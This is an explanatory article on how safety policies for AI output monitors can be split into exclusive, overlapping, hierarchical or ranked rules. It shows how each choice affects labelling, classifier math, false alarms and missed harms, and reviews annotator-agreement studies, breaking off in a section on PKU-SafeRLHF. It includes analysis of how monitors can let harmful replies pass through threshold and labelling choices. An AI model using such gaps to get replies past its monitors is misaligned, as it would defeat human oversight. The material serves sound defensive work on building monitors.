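# Should AI safety policies be split into mutually exclusive rules for monitoring?

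## What it means to split a safety policy into rules

An output monitor, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that checks whether an AI system's text breaks a safety policy. It sits between the AI system and the user, and the operator can use its result to decide whether to block a reply, send it to a human reviewer or just log it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the monitor estimates harm again at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the operator can stop a reply partway through.

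A safety policy usually consists of written rules. Each rule is one condition that an output can violate, such as "do not reveal a private person's home address". Whoever writes the policy has to decide how many rules there are and where each one stops. Those choices determine what human labellers have to decide, what the monitor learns to predict and what the operator counts in its statistics. One old and attractive idea is to make the rules mutually exclusive (or disjoint), so that no output can violate more than one.

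### From a written policy to a trained monitor

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the traditional way to build a safety classifier. Staff gather thousands of examples of safe and unsafe text, label them under the policy, and train a classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common, so the structure of the rules affects the classifier only through the labels.

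Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe their labelling in unusual detail in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They began with a harm taxonomy, which is a list or tree of named harm categories for labelling outputs, and turned it into written instructions. Then they held regular calibration sessions on the cases where outside annotators and in-house auditors disagreed. For the audits they drew, in each category, ten samples that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%. They had learned little from random audits, because real harms are rare and labellers easily agree on harmless text. Researchers usually measure problems at this stage by inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent labellers give the same label. They often correct it for the agreement expected by chance, and such a corrected score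 is commonly called kappa.

The form of the labels affects what the model learns. In single-label data, each example has exactly one category. A standard classifier for such data assigns the categories probabilities that sum to one, so a higher probability for one category leaves less for the others. In multi-label data, each example is labeled with every category that applies. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) presents a multi-label monitor that scores seven categories independently and compares each score with its own threshold (0.5 by default). The monitor treats a text as safe if no category is flagged.

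Developers can rewrite a rule without retraining newer monitors such as the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which take the policy and the text together at run time and reason about how the policy applies. These models are slower than conventional classifiers, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) defines the task in a way that fits both routes. The policy is a list of *K* rules. For a given text, the monitor returns a binary verdict (safe or unsafe, regardless of which rule is at issue) and the set *V* of rules that the text violates, which is empty when the text is safe. The rules are mutually exclusive if *V* never has more than one member for any text. A monitor that returns *V* can also be scored more strictly than one that returns only the verdict. Under exact match, a prediction is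 correct only if it includes every violated rule and no others.

### Four ways to divide the same policy

Suppose a user is furious with a former colleague, and the AI system replies with the colleague's name and home address and urges the user to go there and frighten the colleague. The reply involves privacy, harassment and threats.

Published policies already divide an act such as posting someone's home address to intimidate them among several categories. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, puts home addresses under Privacy, and threats and intimidation under Nonviolent Crimes. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has at least four relevant headings: it lists intimidation of individuals under violence, misuse of non-public contact details under privacy, harassment under abusive conduct, and doxxing (exposing someone's personal details so that others can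 target them) under surveillance.

With **mutually exclusive rules**, the drafter has to assign the reply to one rule and write the others to exclude it. For instance, the reply could fall under the threats rule if the privacy rule covered only disclosures made without a threat. Platform regulation has a similar example. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), the European Commission sets out the categories in which online platforms report their content moderation. Cyber harassment is one row. A platform that wants to report doxing separately may declare that its harassment row excludes doxing and then add a row for it. The Commission's illustration has 3 cases of harassment and 7 of doxing, and all the rows together add up to the category total of 15.

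**Overlapping rules** each cover every case that fits them, even if another rule covers it too. The address reply violates the rules on privacy, harassment and threats, so *V* has three members, and nobody has to decide which of the three topics the reply is mainly about.

A **hierarchy** arranges the rules as a tree. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) uses a simple one, which divides categories into subcategories and then divides those again. Privacy, harassment and threats might all fall under a broader rule against targeting a person. The address reply would then have one label at the upper level and still have three at the lower level. A tree specifies how each rule relates to the broader rule above it, but not whether rules on the same branch may overlap. The MLCommons team was already considering tags that would put one test item in several categories.

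A **precedence order** ranks overlapping rules so that only the highest-ranked one counts when an output violates several. If threats outrank harassment and harassment outranks privacy, the operator files the address reply as a threat. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) similarly recommends that policy writers state which policy takes precedence in a conflict and which of several violations is dominant. The guide's sample spam policy ends with an instruction to apply the highest-severity policy when spam is mixed with abuse or violence.

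A stronger kind of precedence changes whether a rule is broken at all. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,000 written policies, includes exception rules, which take priority over an ordinary rule and waive it in a stated context. For example, an exception might let a system give out an address to someone serving court papers. When it applies, there is no privacy violation to rank, whereas under the severity ranking the violation still occurs but isn't recorded.

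### Where the exclusivity sits

"Our categories are exclusive" can mean that no possible output satisfies two of the definitions. It can also mean that each training example is labeled with one category, even though the definitions overlap. Or it can mean that the operator takes one action on each reply, however many rules the reply broke.

These differ in practice. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a monitor for users' prompts rather than outputs, though the labelling problem is the same. Every training example has one primary label from a set of 75, and each label combines a verdict with a category. But at run time the model may output several categories for a prompt that carries several kinds of risk. For the final decision, the developers reduce the model's output to safe or unsafe, and they leave it to the application to block the prompt, log it or pass it to a person.

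The monitor in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) returns only a binary verdict, and its developers use the categories to balance the training data and break down test results. Filing something like the address reply under privacy rather than threats would change the mix of training examples and the per-category scores, but nothing a user would notice directly. In *AILuminate*, from MLCommons, a test prompt may have a single hazard category, but the response may be unacceptable under several, and the human annotators only have to decide whether it is unacceptable under any category.

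So an operator who wants one label per example, or one action per reply, does not need mutually exclusive definitions. The definitions can overlap as long as a precedence order determines which one applies.

### Exclusive, exhaustive, independently checkable

People often confuse exclusivity with two other properties. Rules are exhaustive if together they cover every output the policy is meant to forbid; in the notation above, *V* is never empty for such an output. A rule is independently checkable if a judge can decide whether an output violates it without knowing the verdict on any other rule.

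Glaese, McAleese and colleagues chose the last of these in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, and kept them "short and standalone" so that an annotator could understand one rule without reading the rest. One rule forbids threatening statements and another forbids financial advice, and a single reply could break both. The team said they were not aiming for a complete set. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) takes a similar approach with AI agents. Each rule contains one constraint, and each label (violation or no violation) applies to one rule paired with one record of what the agent did.

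A toy policy shows how far apart the properties are. Say its authors want to forbid revealing home addresses, making threats and harassing people, and consider some ways they might write it:

| Rules | Exclusive? | Exhaustive? | Each independently checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reveals a home address"; "makes a threat" | No: a reply can do both | No: harassment without a threat escapes | Yes |
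| "Makes a threat"; "reveals a home address and does not break the threat rule" | Yes | No: harassment still escapes | No: the address rule waits on the threat rule |
| "Reveals a home address"; "makes a threat"; "does anything else we forbid, and breaks neither rule above" | No: addresses and threats still overlap | Yes | No: the catch-all waits on both other rules |

The catch-all in the bottom row is a residual category, which covers harms that fit no named rule. Adding one is the standard way to make a list exhaustive, but it makes the list somewhat harder to check. The European Commission reserves its Category 15 for violations of a platform's terms that belong in none of Categories 1 to 14, so a moderator has to rule out fourteen categories before using it. Making rules exclusive by subtraction has the same drawback, because "an address, but no threat" requires a judgement about threats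 every time. A policy with the single rule "do not produce anything harmful" has all three properties, but it doesn't help anyone find out what went wrong.

### The case for exclusive rules

Mutually exclusive rules are attractive partly because they make it clear who is responsible for a failure. If every bad output belongs to one rule, it can belong to one team, so when the monitor misses the address reply, the privacy and harassment staff don't have to argue over who should repair the training data. Routing is also simpler when each item has only one label. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the example of an application that automatically blocks a high-confidence cyber-abuse prompt and sends a doubtful request for regulated advice to a larger model or a human reviewer. A reply with three labels may go to three queues unless somebody has written a tie-break.

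The counts also come out clean. Under exclusive rules the totals per rule add up to the number of bad outputs, whereas the address reply, under overlapping ones, is one reply that adds three to the sum. Platforms do care about this. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that, from the April–June 2025 reporting period, the company counts a terminated channel only once even if it broke several guidelines. (That is exclusivity in the counting of actions, and the guidelines themselves can overlap as much as they like.)

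Mutually exclusive rules also simplify labelling and training. Markov and colleagues tried to make their categories "as mutually exclusive as possible" to minimise ambiguity, even though their model predicted each category separately. A labeller who knows that exactly one answer is right can stop after finding it. A model trained on those answers has one target per example, and its designers don't have to wonder whether a missing second label means that the category doesn't apply or that nobody checked.

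### The case against

The most obvious objection is that harms don't fall neatly into separate categories. *AILuminate* reminds annotators that a response with sexual content may already be unacceptable under sex-related crimes or child sexual exploitation. In the address reply, too, the overlap comes from the harm itself rather than from how the rules are drafted, because the address makes the urging dangerous. If one rule covers the threat and another covers the disclosure, a single harm is split between them.

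Mutually exclusive rules need boundaries between them, and the counts under each rule depend on where someone chose to put those boundaries, which is partly arbitrary. In the Commission's doxing example, a platform that counts doxing as harassment would report ten cases of harassment, while a platform with identical content and a separate doxing category would report three. Each platform's counts add up, but a reader who compares them without the explanatory note will conclude that the first platform has more than three times as much harassment.

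Exclusive labels also lose information. Li and colleagues require their monitor to name every violated rule. They argue that this lets auditors see which rules each flag is based on and gives the model a more detailed training signal than a verdict alone. A single label for the address reply keeps some of that benefit, but an auditor who later searches the logs for leaked addresses won't find the reply if it is labeled only "threat".

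The loss gets worse when operators change the policy. MLCommons lets implementers leave out hazards that are harmless in their setting, and customisable monitors accept whatever rules the operator supplies. Suppose the operator of a crime-fiction service switches off the rule on threats. If the address reply was labelled only as a threat, no remaining rule will flag it, even though it gives out a real person's address. If the rules overlapped, the privacy rule would still flag it.

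A defender of exclusive rules can fairly reply that the extra information from more labels is useful only if people and models apply the labels correctly. A log that includes the privacy label in only half the cases where it applies may mislead an auditor more than a log that isn't meant to record privacy at all.

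## What theory says about exclusive and overlapping labels

The effect of a missing second label depends on how the monitor turns its scores into probabilities and how the operator uses those probabilities. A developer can calculate much of this before training anything.

### Softmax and sigmoids

For each text, a neural classifier first computes a raw score for every rule, $f_1, \dots, f_K$, and then converts the scores into probabilities. One common conversion is softmax:

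$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the classes, which is why a single-label classifier's probabilities add up to one. Since most text is harmless, a monitor with a softmax layer also needs a class for "safe". The other common conversion is a separate sigmoid for each rule:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f_i}}$$

Softmax suits rules that exclude each other. When rules overlap, sigmoids are a better fit because each probability depends only on its own score, so a reply can get 0.95 for both privacy and threats.

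The trouble starts when a developer uses softmax for rules that overlap after all. Suppose a reply clearly breaks both rule A and rule B, each annotator may choose only one label, and the annotators split evenly. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen label. Its average over the annotators is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_A - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_B$$

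and because $p_A$ and $p_B$ can't add up to more than one, the average is lowest when both are 0.5. If the operator flags a reply only when some rule scores above 0.6, this reply gets through, even though $p_A + p_B = 1$ and the model is therefore certain that the reply is unsafe. More training data won't help, because 0.5 really is the share of annotators who chose each label. A threshold of 0.4 would catch this reply but miss one that breaks three rules and scores 0.33 on each.

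Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2019), in *Multilabel reductions*, analysed five common ways of training a multi-label model with simpler losses, and they describe an extreme version of the same problem. If all of *L* labels certainly apply, ideal sigmoids score each label 1, while an ideal softmax scores each label 1/*L*, which looks like a low probability. (Their proofs assume that every example has at least one label, so "safe" has to count as a label before the results carry over to monitors.)

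Softmax scores therefore aren't comparable between texts. A reply that certainly breaks both rule A and rule B scores 0.5 on A, the same as a reply that has an even chance of breaking A and is otherwise harmless.

Single labels also distort the order of the rules. Let $y_i$ be 1 if a reply breaks rule *i* and 0 otherwise. If annotators pick one of the violated rules at random, Menon and colleagues show that the ideal score for rule *i* is the average of

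$$\frac{y_i}{\sum_j y_j}$$

so each violation counts for less when the reply breaks other rules too. Imagine a kind of reply that half the time breaks the privacy, harassment and threat rules together, and half the time breaks only a rule on spam. All four rules have a probability of 0.5. The spam rule still scores 0.5, but the other three score about 0.17 each. Someone who sorts a review queue by these scores will look at spam first, purely because the more serious harms come in a bundle.

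Replacing softmax with sigmoids does not fix the labels. If the developer trains sigmoids on the same single labels and counts every missing label as "no", the reply that breaks A and B again scores 0.5 on each. This is worse than softmax in one respect, because sigmoid scores don't have to sum to the probability of harm, so the operator can no longer add them up to see that the reply is certainly unsafe. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the error to the missing labels. According to its main theorem, filling them in with estimates from another model or from domain knowledge can give a lower expected error than filling in "no" everywhere, as long as the estimates are at least as reliable as "no". That condition is demanding for rare harms, where "no" is nearly always right.

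Many newer monitors are language models that write out the violated rules, and a language model chooses each token by softmax. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 models classify texts with several labels, such as tweets that express several emotions. The models output the labels one at a time and usually put nearly all of the probability on a single label at each step. On the tweets, the second most likely label at the first step was not the next label in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. Fine-tuning concentrated the probability even more. An operator therefore can't treat the probabilities at the first step as the monitor's confidence in each rule, because a rule with a probability near zero at that step can still appear in the final list.

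One way around this is to score all the labels at once. *Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026) gives every label its own token and computes a single softmax over those tokens. Training spreads the target probability over all the labels that apply, and at run time the method selects every label with enough probability. The paper doesn't specify the exact target or the selection rule. If the target is an even split, the ideal score for each label that applies is again one divided by the number of such labels, so a fixed threshold has the same problem as before.

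### The best prediction depends on the score

Suppose that annotators give every label that applies and that the monitor's probabilities are perfect. The best prediction still depends on how it will be scored. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012), in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, compare two measures. Hamming loss is the fraction of labels that the model gets wrong, so minimising it maximises per-label accuracy. Minimising subset 0/1 loss is the same as maximising exact match. A monitor minimises Hamming loss by considering each rule separately and predicting a violation if its probability is above 0.5, but it maximises exact match by predicting the most probable complete set of labels.

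These can be different answers. Say that for some ambiguous reply the probability of no violation is 0.4, the probability that it breaks only A is 0.3, and the probability that it breaks A and B is 0.3. Rule A then has a total probability of 0.6 and rule B has 0.3. The expected scores are:

| Predicted violations | Exact match | Per-label accuracy | Correct binary verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
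| A | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The best possible monitor for exact match will label this reply safe, even though the reply is more likely than not to be harmful, because the probability of harm is split between two sets of labels, each less likely than the empty set. A monitor that maximizes per-label accuracy will predict "A", which at least gets the reply flagged.

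The F-measure, a common score that combines precision and recall, gives another result, with "A" and "A and B" tied at 0.5, ahead of "none" at 0.4. *Optimizing the F-Measure in Multi-Label Classification* explains that this measure needs its own, more complex procedure. Developers can also compromise between Hamming loss and exact match. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) introduces losses with a single parameter that moves from the first to the second.

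Dembczyński and colleagues prove that Hamming loss and exact match lead to the same prediction if the labels are independent given the text, or if the most probable set of labels has a probability of at least 0.5. The two can conflict only on texts that meet neither condition. On those texts, a monitor with ideal predictions for Hamming loss can fall almost 0.5 short of the best possible exact match. A monitor with ideal predictions for exact match can fall short of the best possible per-label accuracy by nearly $(m-2)/(m+2)$ for *m* labels when *m* is above three, which is 0.76 for fifteen rules.

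Exclusive rules have this problem too. Suppose "safe" has a probability of 0.4 and three mutually exclusive rules have 0.2 each. The reply passes if the operator picks the most probable class, and it also passes if the operator checks each rule against a threshold of 0.5, even though the probability of harm is again 0.6. Splitting the policy into more exclusive rules makes this mistake easier to make, because the probability of harm is divided among more rules while "safe" remains a single class.

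The remedy is to work out the probability that the reply breaks any rule at all and compare that with a threshold. (The threshold doesn't have to be 0.5. If a missed harm is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the operator should flag anything above 0.1.) Exclusive rules have a real advantage here, since the probability of harm is simply the sum of the rules' probabilities. For overlapping rules the separate probabilities only give a range:

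$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{unsafe}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

In the ambiguous reply above, probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B mean that the probability of breaking at least one rule could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. It is actually 0.6, because B never occurs without A in that example. A developer who wants to keep overlapping rules can get this probability by training one more output for the binary verdict, which is a fairly small change.

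### Two ways to make overlapping rules exclusive

A drafter can mechanically turn any list of overlapping rules into an exclusive one. One method is to give every combination of violations its own cell. The address reply, which breaks the rules on privacy, harassment and threats, would go in the cell "privacy, harassment and threats". Other cells would include "privacy only" and "privacy and threats". Each of *K* rules is either broken or not, which gives $2^K$ combinations. In one of them nothing is broken, so there are up to $2^K - 1$ violating cells. That is 7 for three rules, 31 for five and 32,767 for fifteen.

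Researchers call this method the label powerset. It keeps all the information but leaves few training examples for each combination. With five rules, 10,000 violating examples spread evenly would put about 320 in each of the 31 combinations, and with fifteen rules most combinations would have none. Real examples are spread far less evenly, and developers often drop combinations that never occur in training. Dembczyński and colleagues point out that ignoring unseen combinations effectively sets their probability to zero. In one of their simulations, with 50 training examples and up to 20 unrelated labels, the powerset classifier did badly, probably because there were so many combinations.

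The other method puts the rules in a fixed order and subtracts. Let $R_i$ be the set of outputs that break rule *i*. The new exclusive rules are

$$D_1 = R_1, \qquad D_i = R_i \setminus (R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_{i-1})$$

so there are only *K* cells. This is the precedence order from before, now written into the definitions.

Neither method changes which outputs the policy covers. Let $U = R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_K$ be the set of outputs that the original rules cover. If every combination of rules has its own cell, each output falls into exactly one cell, the one for the set of rules it breaks. An output breaks at least one rule exactly when it lies in $U$, so the violating cells together make up $U$.

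Subtracting the earlier sets from each $R_i$ gives disjoint cells $D_i$ that together still make up *U*. If rule *i* is the first in the order that an output in *U* breaks, the output is in $R_i$ and in none of the earlier sets, so it belongs to $D_i$. It can't belong to an earlier cell, because it breaks no earlier rule, or to a later one, because every later cell leaves out $R_i$. Each $D_i$ is also part of $R_i$, so the cells contain no outputs from outside *U*.

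Let *H* be everything the drafters wanted to forbid. The gap in their policy is the part of *H* outside *U*. Splitting the rules doesn't change *U*, so it doesn't change the gap. Suppose the AI system explains how to loosen the brakes on a neighbour's car. A policy on addresses, threats and harassment misses this whether it is written as three overlapping rules, seven cells or three subtracted rules. To cover it, someone has to widen a rule or write a new one.

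However, the method does affect the monitor's predictions. The ambiguous reply had probabilities of 0.4 for no violation, 0.3 for A only and 0.3 for both A and B. These are already powerset cells, and the most probable is "no violation", which is the exact-match answer. If the drafter puts A first when subtracting overlaps, the A class has 0.6 and the monitor flags the reply. If B comes first, B and "A without B" have 0.3 each, so "no violation" is the most probable class at 0.4 and the reply passes. A monitor that picks the most probable class would therefore pass or flag the same reply depending on an order that someone may have chosen to keep reports tidy. Adding up the violating cells first gives a 0.6 probability of a violation regardless of the order.

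### How detector errors add up

So far the probabilities have been perfect. Suppose instead that a policy has 15 rules, each with its own detector, and that the operator blocks an output if any detector fires. Each detector wrongly fires on 1% of safe outputs. If these false alarms are independent, the share of safe outputs that the operator blocks is

$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 0.14$$

On a service where 100 out of 100,000 replies are harmful, 15 detectors with a 1% false-alarm rate each would together raise about 14,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 for a single detector. To bring the overall rate down to 1%, each of the 15 would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.067%.

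Several detectors help when an output breaks several rules. If two detectors each catch 80% of the violations of their own rule and their misses are independent, together they catch $1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%$ of the outputs that violate both rules.

Both figures depend on the assumption of independence:

| | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe outputs flagged by 15 detectors | 15% | 14% | 1% |
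| Double violations caught by two detectors | 100% | 96% | 80% |

When detectors' errors coincide, the operator gets fewer false alarms but loses the benefit of the second detector. Detectors that share a base model or training data probably make some of the same mistakes. A harmless joke in unfamiliar slang might set off several of them, and they might all miss a threat in a language with little training data. In that case, the 14% estimate is too pessimistic and the 96% estimate is too optimistic.

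Dembczyński and colleagues give a small example in which per-label scores don't show whether errors are correlated. If two labels each have a 10% error rate, both are right 81% of the time when the errors are independent and 90% of the time when the errors are identical. In a simulation where each label has 10% independent random noise, they note that even the best possible model gets the complete set wrong with probability $1 - 0.9^m$ for *m* labels. For 20 labels this is 88%. A poor exact-match score on a long policy may therefore be weak evidence about the quality of the individual detectors.

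False alarms build up because each separate detector adds another chance of flagging a safe output, whether or not the rules overlap. Fifteen exclusive rules with fifteen independent detectors would also flag 14% of safe outputs. An operator can avoid this build-up, with either kind of rule, by setting one threshold on the overall probability of harm.

The subtraction method lowers recall, however. If rule A comes before rule B, the developer trains B's detector to treat outputs that violate both rules as negatives. When A's detector misses such a double violation, B's detector should not flag it either if its training has worked, so the two catch about 80% of double violations instead of 96%. If double violations make up a share *q* of all violating outputs, total recall is $0.80 + 0.16q$ with overlapping detectors and 0.80 with subtraction. When *q* is a quarter, the difference is four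 percentage points.

### Chains of classifiers

Softmax treats every pair of labels as mutually exclusive, and separate sigmoids score each label without using any relations between labels. Models in between use the verdict on one rule to help predict the verdict on another.

Whether this can help depends on how the rules are related. Across a whole dataset, replies that reveal addresses may often be threatening as well, which Dembczyński's team call marginal dependence. But the monitor may be able to judge each rule well from the text without using this relation. Conditional dependence means that the verdicts are still related once the text is known. Suppose a reply gives an address in a menacing tone and it's unclear whether the scene is fictional. The reply breaks both the privacy rule and the threat rule if the scene is real, and neither if it is fictional, so the monitor can be unsure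 about each verdict and still know that the two will match.

Conditional dependence is the kind that matters for exact match. Marginal dependence can still help when data are scarce, because two rules with similar boundaries can share training examples.

A classifier chain is a simple way to use such relations. Read, Pfahringer and colleagues (2019), in *Classifier Chains*, review the method. The developer arranges one yes-or-no classifier per label in some order and feeds the output of each classifier to all the later ones as an extra input. This matches the product rule of probability:

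$$P(y_1, \dots, y_K \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\prod_{i=2}^{K} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The rules can overlap to any degree. If threats usually come with harassment in the training data, the harassment classifier can learn to raise its estimate after a "yes" on threats. If the drafters have made the two rules exclusive, it can learn to lower it.

The usual chain settles each label before moving to the next, so it can miss the most probable combination. In the review's example with three labels, the most probable combination is (0, 1, 0), with a probability of 0.288, but the chain picks (1, 0, 1), which has a probability of 0.268 and differs on every label. Finding the best combination for certain means checking all $2^K$ combinations of $K$ labels, so in practice people check only some.

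The order of the labels also matters, at least when the classifiers are imperfect, because an early mistake becomes an input to every later classifier. Six labels can be ordered in 720 ways. Read and colleagues show that swapping the last two labels can noticeably change the accuracy, and they conclude that the best order depends on the classifier, the measure and even the test examples. The order that makes a monitor most accurate may therefore not be a natural order of precedence for the policy.

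In theory, per-label accuracy requires no model of how labels depend on each other. Yet *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) notes that dozens of published results show gains on per-label measures from modelling labels together. It argues that chains help because earlier labels serve as useful features for later ones. A linear classifier can't learn "exactly one of these two inputs is on" from the inputs alone, but it can if it also receives an earlier classifier's output for "at least one is on". A more powerful classifier can learn such things from the inputs alone, which makes much of the chain redundant. By this argument, a monitor built on a large language model should gain less from a chain than the small classifiers in the older experiments did, though the theory doesn't predict how much less.

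### Graphs of labels, and when exclusion helps

A drafter often knows how two labels relate without needing a model to discover it. Deng, Ding and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs*, built this kind of knowledge into a classifier for pictures of objects. Their graph has two kinds of edges. A hierarchy edge means that one label implies another, as "husky" implies "dog". An exclusion edge means that two labels can't both apply, as with "dog" and "cat". Two labels with no edge between them may overlap. For example, a husky may or may not be a puppy.

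The model gives zero probability to any combination that contradicts the graph. For each remaining combination it adds up the scores of the labels that are present, raises *e* to that sum, and divides by the total over all permitted combinations. If every pair of labels has an exclusion edge, the only permitted combinations are each label alone and no label at all, and the result is a softmax with a built-in "none of the above":

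$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

If there are no edges, all $2^K$ combinations are possible and the formula splits into *K* separate sigmoids. Softmax and sigmoids are two extremes of one model. A policy can mix them, making labels mutually exclusive only when they can't both apply.

Deng and colleagues tested this on 1.2 million training images from 1,000 mutually exclusive classes. They replaced some specific labels with coarser ones, so that some huskies were labelled only "dog", and then measured how often each classifier picked the right specific class. With 90% of the labels replaced, the graph model was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for a softmax trained only on the remaining specific labels and 9.3% for independent sigmoids. When all the labels were specific, the graph model and the softmax were both right 62.6% of the time.

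True constraints therefore help most when the labels are incomplete. If an annotator has written only "dog", the graph lets the model rule out every breed of cat and divide the probability among the breeds of dog. If the annotator has written "husky", there is nothing left to infer. (The experiment used hierarchy and exclusion edges together, so it can't show how much exclusion contributed on its own. The test classes were also exclusive, which puts sigmoids at a disadvantage.)

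A softmax over all the labels, coarse and specific, gave the most surprising result. It wrongly treated "dog" and "husky" as exclusive, yet it reached 52.9%, only a little behind the correct graph, and the two were level at 41.5% when 99% of the labels were replaced. Deng's team suggest that the false assumption did little damage because most pictures labelled "dog" weren't huskies. The same reasoning suggests that false exclusivity would do little harm between safety rules that rarely apply together, such as financial advice and threats. It would do more harm between threats and harassment, because under an exclusion edge the two probabilities can't add up to more than one.

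A safety policy probably contains few labels that truly exclude each other. The graph describes labels for a single object, whereas a reply is more like a photograph with several objects in it. A dog can't be a cat, but a photograph can show both, and a reply can threaten someone in one sentence and give out an address in the next. Grades of severity are one exception. "The worst threat in this reply is vague" and "the worst threat in this reply is specific" can't both be true, because a reply has only one highest grade.

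Implications are easier to find, and *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) builds a monitor around them. Separate classifiers first estimate the probability of each harm category and of "unsafe". The monitor then combines these estimates with weighted statements such as "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm" and "self-harm implies unsafe". For every possible combination of true and false labels, it multiplies the combination's probability by $e^w$ for each statement of weight *w* that the combination satisfies.

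As a simple example, suppose the classifiers give 0.7 for self-harm and 0.48 for unsafe, and the only statement is "self-harm implies unsafe" with a weight of 1. The statement multiplies the probabilities of the three label combinations that satisfy it by about 2.72 and leaves the fourth, "self-harm but safe", unchanged. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.62. In a fuller example from the paper, the reasoning step raises it from 0.48 to 0.63.

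Because the statements have weights, they can express relations that usually hold, which the edges in Deng's graph can't. But they require more computation as categories are added, since each new category doubles the number of combinations. Kang and Li therefore also offer a faster version that groups related categories and runs inference within each group.

A good hierarchy of rules may not make a good monitor. According to the review of classifier chains, people usually design hierarchies for human readers, often before anyone has chosen a model, and chain-based methods that ignore the hierarchy can achieve top results on hierarchical problems. A drafter can reasonably arrange rules in a tree because staff find it easier to use, without expecting the tree to improve detection.

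### What the formulas leave open

The gain in recall from overlapping detectors was $0.16q$, where *q* is the share of violating outputs that break both rules. That is about a third of a percentage point when *q* is 2%, which is too small to matter much, and more than six points when *q* is 40%. The theory doesn't determine *q* for a given AI system or how strongly the errors of real detectors are correlated, so both have to be measured.

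It is also unknown how reliably annotators tick the rules that apply. Suppose they may tick several rules but notice each violation only with probability *r*. An ideal sigmoid trained on their labels then scores each violated rule at *r*. If annotators must instead choose one rule, and they split evenly on a reply that breaks two, each rule scores 0.5. Allowing several labels therefore raises the scores for such a reply only if *r* is above 0.5. This makes the earlier worry about half-complete privacy labels precise, but annotation studies are needed to measure *r* and to find out whether people become less careful when they have more boxes to tick.

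The theorems about ideal predictions also assume unlimited data and a model that can represent anything. A real monitor may have only a few hundred examples of its rarest rule. With so few, a softmax might still beat fifteen sigmoids even though it wrongly assumes exclusivity, as it did on the relabelled pictures. Developers would have to train both on the same safety data to find out which is better.

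## Annotation studies: how often people agree on the category of harm

How much a second label is worth depends on how reliably people apply it. Annotation studies come closest to measuring this, through inter-annotator agreement.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, compares the agreement that two annotators reached, $P_o$, with the agreement they would reach if each used every label as often as before but handed the labels out at random, $P_e$:

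$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means that the annotators did no better than chance, and 1 means that they always agreed.

Suppose two annotators each call half of the replies unsafe, and their verdicts match on 90% of them. Chance would give 50%, so kappa is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. They then sort the unsafe replies into five equally common categories and agree on 60%. Chance would give 20%, so kappa is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Some of the fall from 90% to 60% is expected, because two people are less likely to agree by chance when there are five options. But kappa corrects for chance and still drops, so these annotators are worse at categorizing harm than at detecting it.

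Kappa can be low for a rare label even when annotators agree on almost every record. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies organisations' responses to AI incidents rather than harms, but kappa is calculated the same way, and the paper gives the counts behind each figure. Two annotators agreed on "access management" in 92.3% of 300 records, with a kappa of 0.70. They agreed on "conflict of interest protections" in 97% of records, but kappa was only 0.17. One annotator had used that label three times and the other eight, but only once on the same record. Nearly all of their agreement came from records where neither used the label.

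Most safety rules cover rare content, so Markov and colleagues learned little from random audits. They found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled.

When a study has many annotators who each see only some of the texts, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha instead. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and people interpret it much as they do kappa. By a common convention, values between about 0.4 and 0.6 are "moderate" and values from 0.6 to 0.8 are "substantial".

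### Nineteen categories in PKU-SafeRLHF

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, tried to define separate categories of harm for AI replies but had difficulty doing so. Their dataset has 265,000 question-answer pairs, with answers from Llama-family models. More than 28 annotators worked with AI to judge whether each pair was safe, which of 19 harm categories applied, and how severe the harm was on a three-level scale. The categories include animal abuse and endangering national security.

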